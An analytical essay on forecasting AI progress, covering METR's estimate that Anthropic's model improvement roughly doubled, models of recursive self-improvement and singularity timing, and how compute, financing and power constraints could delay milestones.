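Others at METR disagree with Kwa. His argument depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but Anthropic has admitted that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025. One reader of Kwa's argument also suggested that when code is easier to produce, people test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. This objection is serious because the amount of code could then grow greatly with little gain in research.

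Controlled trials measure the effect most directly. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tools have since improved too much for the slowdown to describe current work, but the developers' error is still informative. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold.

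Trials have become harder to run as AI has improved. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to take part, or may leave out the tasks where they would miss it most, which would make the measured uplift too low. Trials also measure uplift on single tasks, so even an accurate estimate for coding doesn't show how much faster the whole company improves its models.

### The companies' measures of automation

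Anthropic has also measured how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Converting this share into a speed-up requires assumptions. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time and didn't help with the rest, people would finish everything in 74% of the time they used to need, an uplift of 1.35. The true uplift could be higher, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower if supervision takes much time.

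OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A successful task is therefore weaker evidence of automation than it seems, because the agent may have needed a person's help to complete it.

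### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, comes closest to measuring the pace of a whole company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the study.

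Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the Anthropic data it could examine, which included test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with the two it believed knew most about measuring the company's acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication.

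The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's description of the result, which is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

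Three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, helped raise its estimate. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who plot only public models therefore see less acceleration.

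The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another. Its overall judgement that the pace had doubled is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and it applies only to well-specified tasks.

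METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is even rougher. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they were weak evidence. In informal Slack polls at the company, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people put little effort into them and because a productivity gain for one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

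The 1.7-fold speed-up that this share implies is therefore uncertain too. Applying 80% to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. A share just over half would still fit METR's statement that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, and would give a central figure of about 1.5.

### Other explanations for the doubling

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation in a comment added after METR's report. The best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and this was almost entirely due to OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor a year later. The 2024 speed-up cannot have come from coding agents, which were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's may simply be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving late.

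METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out. Anthropic could have moved computation from older kinds of training to reinforcement learning, and improved its models faster without its total computation growing any faster. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it believes AI's contribution has grown since.

If scores have risen at a roughly constant rate since October 2025, as nostalgebraist thinks, this account requires the other causes to have faded, by coincidence, about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since the gains from any new training method tend to shrink over time. METR may also have evidence for it in the material that Anthropic redacted. But the public evidence for the acceleration is much stronger than the public evidence for its cause.

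The acceleration might also be partly a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. A forecaster should count a jump only once, as a reduction in the distance left to cover, whereas faster growth continues to bring the date closer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that AI probably had not made researchers productive enough to explain Mythos, which makes another cause more plausible.

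Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than extending the lead. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, because training computation is only one input. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought more data or run more experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

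METR acknowledges that its figure may be too high for two reasons. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a later statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

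### Whether Anthropic's own estimate conflicts with METR's

Anthropic said in August and September that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the pace of research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but less than twice as fast as it would be without it. Anthropic had become less confident that the speed-up was below twofold because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

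These statements are compatible with METR's numbers, because Anthropic estimated only the part of the acceleration that is due to AI. METR guesses that this part is 1.7, which is above Anthropic's minimum and below two. METR's figure also includes models that Anthropic finished training after its August report.

The two organisations also use different baselines. Anthropic compares its pace with that of a hypothetical company that has no AI assistance, whereas METR compares it with Anthropic's actual pace before October 2025, when AI already provided some help. If that earlier help had raised the pace by 10%, METR's 1.7 would become almost 1.9 on Anthropic's baseline, and if it had raised the pace by 20%, slightly above two. Both estimates can therefore be right about the same research, and neither organisation can say with confidence whether the multiple is above or below two.

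What Anthropic published is also in tension with what it wrote privately. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate of acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). "Not yet by a factor of two" was a defensible summary of an estimate of 1.97, but it would have led most readers to assume a lower number.

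### Choosing a multiplier

The right multiplier depends on the pace that the original forecast assumed, as it did for Cotra's 2022 forecast. Epoch found that the industry's pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, and METR found that Anthropic's nearly doubled in late 2025. A comparison by nostalgebraist shows that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, and that progress in the industry's best models has not sped up twice. It would therefore be a mistake for someone whose forecast extends the trend from before 2024 to multiply the two figures and conclude that AI now improves 3.6 times as fast.

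Such a forecaster should apply a multiplier of about 1.9 only once. A forecast that already assumes the industry's pace of 2024 and 2025 needs a smaller correction. For that forecast, METR's estimate of 1.4, based on every developer's models, is more cautious than 1.9, which describes only Anthropic at a time when it was partly catching up. If an event is forecast to be 13 years away at the start of 2027, a multiplier of 1.4 gives a date in spring 2036, and 1.9 gives late 2033. The later date is too cautious if Anthropic now leads the field and keeps up its present pace, which depends mainly on whether AI's help with research keeps increasing.

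## Adding the feedback from AI that does AI research

A constant multiplier such as METR's 1.9 brings the forecast date forward but doesn't produce an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the search for the next one by more than the search gets harder. Economists modeled these two effects long before AI could do research, and most recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion use their model.

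### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain economic growth. In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computation yields, and E is research effort:

rate of increase of A = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant c sets the units. The growth rate of A is its rate of increase divided by A. Doubling the research effort multiplies this growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling the efficiency of the software divides it by 2^β, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

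While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then has both effects at once, and it multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β

is above 1. This ratio is the returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola and the equation has a singularity. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down unless something else, such as a larger supply of chips, adds to the effort.

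Ord uses the letter r for the exponent on A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1 and they are almost equal for the most widely cited estimates (1.386 and 1.39). They can also differ considerably. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 but Ord's exponent is 1.2. Most published estimates of r refer to the ratio.

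### A singularity after 17 months

The most prominent use of this model is in a September working paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more. Their main estimate, reported in Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), is that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing held it back, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

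Li and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. After full automation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months.

1. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
2. The doublings therefore take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on.
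3. The first nine take 17.3 months altogether. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.
4. If the series went on forever, the infinitely many doublings would take 19 months.

A smooth version of the same equation puts the singularity at

T = 1 / ((λ − β) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. A quantity that doubles every 4.5 months grows at a continuous rate of 0.154 a month, so T is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. This differs from 19 months only because "doubling time" has more than one meaning when growth is speeding up.

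| What happens in 4.5 months | Singularity after |
|---|---|
| Software would double if its initial percentage growth rate stayed constant | 16.65 months |
| Software actually doubles, with growth speeding up along the way | 19.0 months |
| Software would double if it gained the same absolute amount every month | 11.5 months |

By the measure used earlier, an intelligence explosion only requires the pace to quadruple. In the smooth version, the pace is inversely proportional to the time left until the singularity, so it quadruples when a quarter of the time is left, after about 12.5 months. Software is then about 35 times as efficient as at the start. This counts only progress in software, though. If training computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, software has to improve about six times as fast as at the start to quadruple the pace of effective compute, and it reaches that speed after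 about 14 months.

The result depends heavily on the starting pace. A doubling time of 4.5 months means 6.3-fold growth a year, close to the higher of the two estimates for algorithms that Genewein and colleagues cite. If software efficiency is instead growing threefold a year when full automation begins, the singularity comes after 28 months in the smooth version, rather than 16.65.

Li and colleagues don't offer any of these figures as a forecast. Chan and colleagues treat the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down.

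### Chance and uncertainty about r

The smooth equation gives a single date, but researchers find ideas at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues therefore model improvements as arriving at random, at an average rate that rises with the quality of the software. They prove that this randomness changes the date of the singularity but not whether it happens, because the threshold stays at r = 1. The spread of dates depends on the size of each improvement.

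| Gain from each improvement | Average time to singularity | Range that holds 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, even a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly can't say whether the singularity is seven months away or nearly five years. It would also be hard to detect in advance. If each improvement is a doubling, an observer would need to see nine of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. That takes about 17 months on average, and usually leaves only one to three months before the singularity. But nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, so the model has to assume one.

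Uncertainty about r has a larger effect. Researchers estimate r by comparing how much software improved with how much effort went into improving it. If efficiency doubled four times while cumulative effort doubled three times, r is 1.33. Dong's *“AI Godfather” Hinton's First RSI Paper*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, says the working paper cites central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. One estimate the paper cites has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09.

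Li and colleagues turn that range into a probability distribution and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. These long delays come from values of r just above 1. With an r of 1.01, for example, the singularity is 54 years away. Combining these figures gives about a 63% chance of a singularity within five years of full automation, if the 90% range is right and nothing outside the model changes the outcome.

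There is good reason to doubt the range, because researchers have no direct record of research effort. For language models, they have instead used the number of published papers on language processing. That leaves out techniques borrowed from other parts of AI, and if the effort behind those techniques grew faster than the number of papers, the estimate of r is too high. Newer indicators don't solve the problem. In August 2026 OpenAI measured 3.1 days of running time by AI agents for every day of human work, but Li and colleagues note that this is not an estimate of effective research labour.

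*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses data from AI laboratories instead. If researchers were the only input, growth rates of about 1.1 for software and 0.85 for researchers would give an r of about 1.3. But counting the computing power used in experiments cuts the return on extra researchers by about a factor of three, to well below 1. The post therefore proposes experiments to settle the matter, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reports that even the working paper calls its evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

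### The time around the loop

The standard equation assumes that a better algorithm increases research effort immediately. In practice, developers have to test the algorithm, often train a new model with it, and deploy that model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". He shows that a singularity depends more on generation time than on how much each generation improves.

His argument is short. Each trip around the loop adds a finite amount to AI's capability, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many trips. If every trip takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into any period, however large the gains. A singularity therefore requires two things:

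- The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- Capability must eventually pass every finite level.

Generation times that halve with every trip shrink fast enough for a singularity. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit even though they approach zero. The gain from each trip can shrink too, as long as the total gain has no upper limit.

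In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the computers' speed reaches infinity after four years. Moravec later found that quadratic growth in their speed, which is slower than exponential growth, is enough for this to work, but linear growth is not.

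Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a tiny part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same. He expects growth to be faster than exponential but without a singularity, and calls this the default.

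So doubling times are a poor guide to whether a singularity is coming. They can shrink towards zero because each new generation brings a larger gain, even if each still takes three months. Rising growth rates are a poor guide too. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would outgrow every exponential but still be finite at every date.

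In the standard model any fixed delay rules out a singularity, and Li and colleagues calculate how fast growth can be without one. With an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay before better software adds to research effort, the total number of doublings achieved eventually doubles every 6.4 months. That is still very fast, but growth takes longer to accelerate. If software was already improving at the 4.5-month doubling time before full automation, the pace of improvement takes about 25 months to quadruple with the delay, compared with 12.5 months without it. Three months is realistic, since Exame reports that training a large model takes at least that long. But some improvements don't require training a new model and would take effect sooner.

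If generation times stop shrinking at some minimum while each generation still improves AI by a constant factor, Ord expects progress to go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. Its growth rate then rises as AI shortens generation times. When they reach their minimum, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some limit. The intelligence explosion happens in the two middle phases. To date it, a forecaster needs to know the minimum generation time, which determines the maximum pace. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

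He also warns that measuring the loop's strength can't confirm that a singularity will follow. A measured r above 1 is evidence for one, but the outcome depends on how returns behave at every future level of capability. Some measures of AI can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. An infinite time horizon would only mean that AI completes every task of the kinds tested, whatever its length. It might still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

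### Whether the loop is strong enough

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, argues that the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion. He calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Smith says he is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen, but he thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way.

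On a scale where 1 means the loop just sustains itself, Naam estimates that the actual strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. A loop that weak would still speed up software progress. In the standard model with growing computing power and r below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of software by 1/(1 − r). If Naam's strength corresponds to r, the multiplier is between about 1.1 and 1.25.

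METR gives a higher estimate, that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the same formula, that implies a strength of about 0.4, which would have to grow only two and a half times to reach 1. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

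Naam could answer that a speed-up doesn't measure the strength of the loop. If a company gets faster by handing its coding to AI, but the next model brings no further speed-up, the company keeps its higher pace without having a self-sustaining loop. This is a fair reply, because a loop's strength is the effect of one improvement on the next, and a single comparison between two years doesn't isolate that effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar disagreement in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). Some observers see AI's current role in research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages.

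METR's result therefore makes a feedback strength as low as 0.1 less plausible, but it doesn't show that the strength will reach 1. A series of speed-ups, each resulting from a better model, would be evidence for that if computing power and staff grew no faster than before.

The optimistic estimates of r also have weaknesses. The value of 1.40 for λ is especially hard to accept. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in Jones's model, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and going from thousands of researchers to millions would immediately make it about 16,000 times as fast. That is far beyond the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues predict. This value can't hold over such a range, even if it fits the historical data.

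Lowering λ changes the date even if β is also lower and r stays the same. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, for example, r is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before instead of 76%. The singularity then arrives after 23 months rather than 17. Calculating a date therefore requires the values of both λ and β, not just their ratio.

Another assumption is that r stays above 1. Li and colleagues cite the working paper's point that physical limits must eventually push it below 1, which rules out a singularity. An intelligence explosion could still happen first, because at the central values software has to become only 35 times as efficient before the pace of its progress quadruples. That would be about two years' progress at the earlier pace. An explosion therefore requires the estimate of r to hold only a little beyond the range of recent experience, which makes the case for it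 much stronger than the case for a singularity.

The equation also assumes that a constant share of AI labour goes into improving AI. Companies need computing power to serve customers and may want to use more of it for safety as AI becomes more capable. According to Li and colleagues, setting aside a constant share for other uses only delays the singularity. Setting aside half makes the wait 2.6 times as long. A rising share can prevent the singularity altogether. At the central values, the share would have to reach 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

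Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption of full automation. In his model, more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work on the tasks it can already do. With computing power and human labour fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but never learns to choose good experiments, the people who still have to choose them will hold up the research. AI that learns every task but hardly improves in efficiency will add too little labour to sustain the feedback.

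Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. When he draws values for the uncertain quantities at random, an explosion happens in 49% of cases. That is lower than the 74% chance that r is above 1, partly because the 74% figure assumes full automation. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other quantity.

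The standard model may also underestimate the feedback, because it represents better AI only as more AI. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. An AI much better than any human researcher might find ideas that no number of human researchers would find in the same time. Nobody has data on this, because all the estimates of r come from research done by people.

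The evidence suggests that a self-sustaining loop after full automation is about as likely as not. Naam's estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, but estimates of r well above 1 mostly leave out the computing power needed for experiments. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines that need.

### What feedback does to a date

Suppose a forecaster expects full automation of AI research at the start of 2036 and superintelligence four years later, at the start of 2040, if software keeps improving at its old pace. The table shows how the second date changes with r, assuming the same starting pace and β as before and fixed computing power.

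| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | Spring 2045 |
| 1.0 | The same length | Start of 2040 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Early 2038 |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | Spring 2037 |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | August 2036 |

Feedback after full automation can bring this date forward by at most four years, because the forecaster doesn't expect full automation until 2036. If r is clearly above 1, its exact value has little effect on the date. Raising r from 1.39 to 1.9 brings the date forward by less than nine months, while a three-year error in the automation date shifts it by three years.

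The top row is likely too pessimistic, because computing power will probably keep growing. In the standard model with r below 1, software eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as the computing power that runs the AI researchers, with both measured in orders of magnitude. If r is 0.8, that ratio is four. With computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, software would eventually improve by 2.2 orders of magnitude a year, up from 0.8 at the start, and effective compute would grow about twice as fast. If r is 0.9, effective compute would eventually grow about four times as fast as at the start, though it would take more than three years to approach that pace. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible with r slightly below 1, as long as people keep buying more chips.

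AI speeds up research before it can do all of it, which also brings the automation date forward. Davidson's 2023 model, one of the calibrated takeoff models listed by Lermen (2026), includes this effect by letting AI take over research tasks gradually. In the rerun of the model, adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Counted from 2023, the wait fell from 30 years to 20, as it would if the pace were 1.5 times as fast throughout. A pace that rose by just under 4% a year would have the same effect, and would slightly more than double by 2043. So even in a model built around feedback, most of the wait passes before the feedback becomes strong.

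In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the feedback loop, once running, would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They defined a year of progress by the recent pace from hardware and software together, but counted only the loop's gains from software.

The choice of year matters in the example with an r of 1.39. The first 12 months after full automation contain only about 21 months of software progress at the old pace, whereas the 12 months that begin three months later contain 35. Dating the explosion from the day AI took over the research would therefore put it several months too early, even if the feedback loop were as strong as Chan and colleagues estimate.

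## Allowing for bottlenecks and deliberate slowdowns

To keep a date near 2040 after the fast progress of 2025 and 2026, a forecaster has to expect something to slow AI down considerably. For example, an event forecast to be 13 years away at the start of 2027 would arrive in 2040 if progress kept to the assumed pace. If progress instead runs at 1.4 times that pace until 2030, it must then slow by 37% for the event to arrive in 2040. If it runs at 1.9 times that pace, it must slow by 62%.

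AI progress could slow for technical reasons, such as a shortage of chips, even if no one wants it to. Companies and governments can also slow it deliberately. These two kinds of slowdown affect the forecast date of an intelligence explosion in different ways.

### Money, chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chip supply is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

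The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world total.

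For the quadrupling to continue, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed today's world output in 2034. Epoch AI therefore thinks such growth can continue only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

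Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What a developer needs | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
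| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors who are unsure of their returns tend to commit money in stages, checking the results of each before going further. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait, so the stages get longer. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as projected from the 2025 trend.

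A year later, the slowdown had not yet appeared in the leading companies' budgets. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's spending, and by late 2026 that growth was threefold. Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the budgets of two companies are a poor test of the argument, because those companies can grow quickly for several years by taking a larger share, even if the world builds factories no faster.

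Money could run short before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the capital spending of five large technology companies on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, so they would have to borrow or raise the difference. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth.

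A similar calculation applies to electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity tripled every year for five more years, it would reach about 460 gigawatts, several times the power used by all the world's AI in mid-2026. More efficient chips help, but the fourfold growth in computing power already includes their contribution.

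Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them further would no longer make economic sense. If runs stop getting longer, training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers make up the difference by using more chips at once.

Progress need not stop suddenly. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that the trends in computing, investment, data and energy could all continue until 2030. The case for expecting a slowdown is much stronger for the 2030s, which is when progress would have to slow to keep the estimated date near 2040.

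### From slower computing to later milestones

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the computing power available for experiments. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows AI progress through both smaller training runs and fewer algorithmic discoveries.

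Horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. Combined with the model, this implies that their growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means orders of magnitude a year. If computing power grows half as fast on that scale, so do time horizons.

They checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used the same algorithms with different amounts of computation. Horizons rose with computation in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, as the forecasting model requires, though the line flattened slightly at the top. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two families.

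The forecast uses OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the data is real, the delay for a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

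The 2033 date already looks too late. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, and a month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings more. Those doublings would take until spring 2027 if horizons double every four months, and until March 2028 at the old rate of seven months. At either rate, AI would reach month-long tasks before the slowdown had much effect, so the method matters more for events further off.

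The table applies the same proportionality to the event that was 13 years away at the start of 2027. Computing power grows fourfold a year until 2030 and then at the rate shown. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year.

| Growth in computing power from 2030 | Pace 1.4 times until 2030 | Pace 1.9 times until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | Spring 2036 | Late 2033 |
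| 2.5-fold, like new capacity since 2024 | Mid-2039 | Late 2035 |
| 1.7-fold, if spending grows 30% a year | Mid-2046 | Start of 2040 |
| 1.3-fold, if spending stays flat | 2063 | 2050 |

With the lower multiplier, a date of 2040 requires only that the leading companies slow to the rate at which the world has recently been adding chips. With the higher multiplier, the investment boom also has to fade. The bottom row is somewhat too pessimistic, because a flat budget would keep enlarging the stock of chips faster than that row assumes for some years.

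In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR predicted a milder effect, with limits on computing slowing the growth of time horizons somewhat and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such investment makes up little of the loss. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth in computing power still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But they assume that no amount of extra AI labour can replace experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

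### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a laboratory with computing power K and researchers L, a standard formula is

research effort = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

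Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then gives the laboratory 1,000 times as many researchers but no more chips.

| σ | Relationship | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 |
| 1 | Borderline | 32 |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 330 |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double the research effort, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. Researchers could make up for most of the missing chips if σ is 2.58, by designing better experiments and testing ideas on a small scale.

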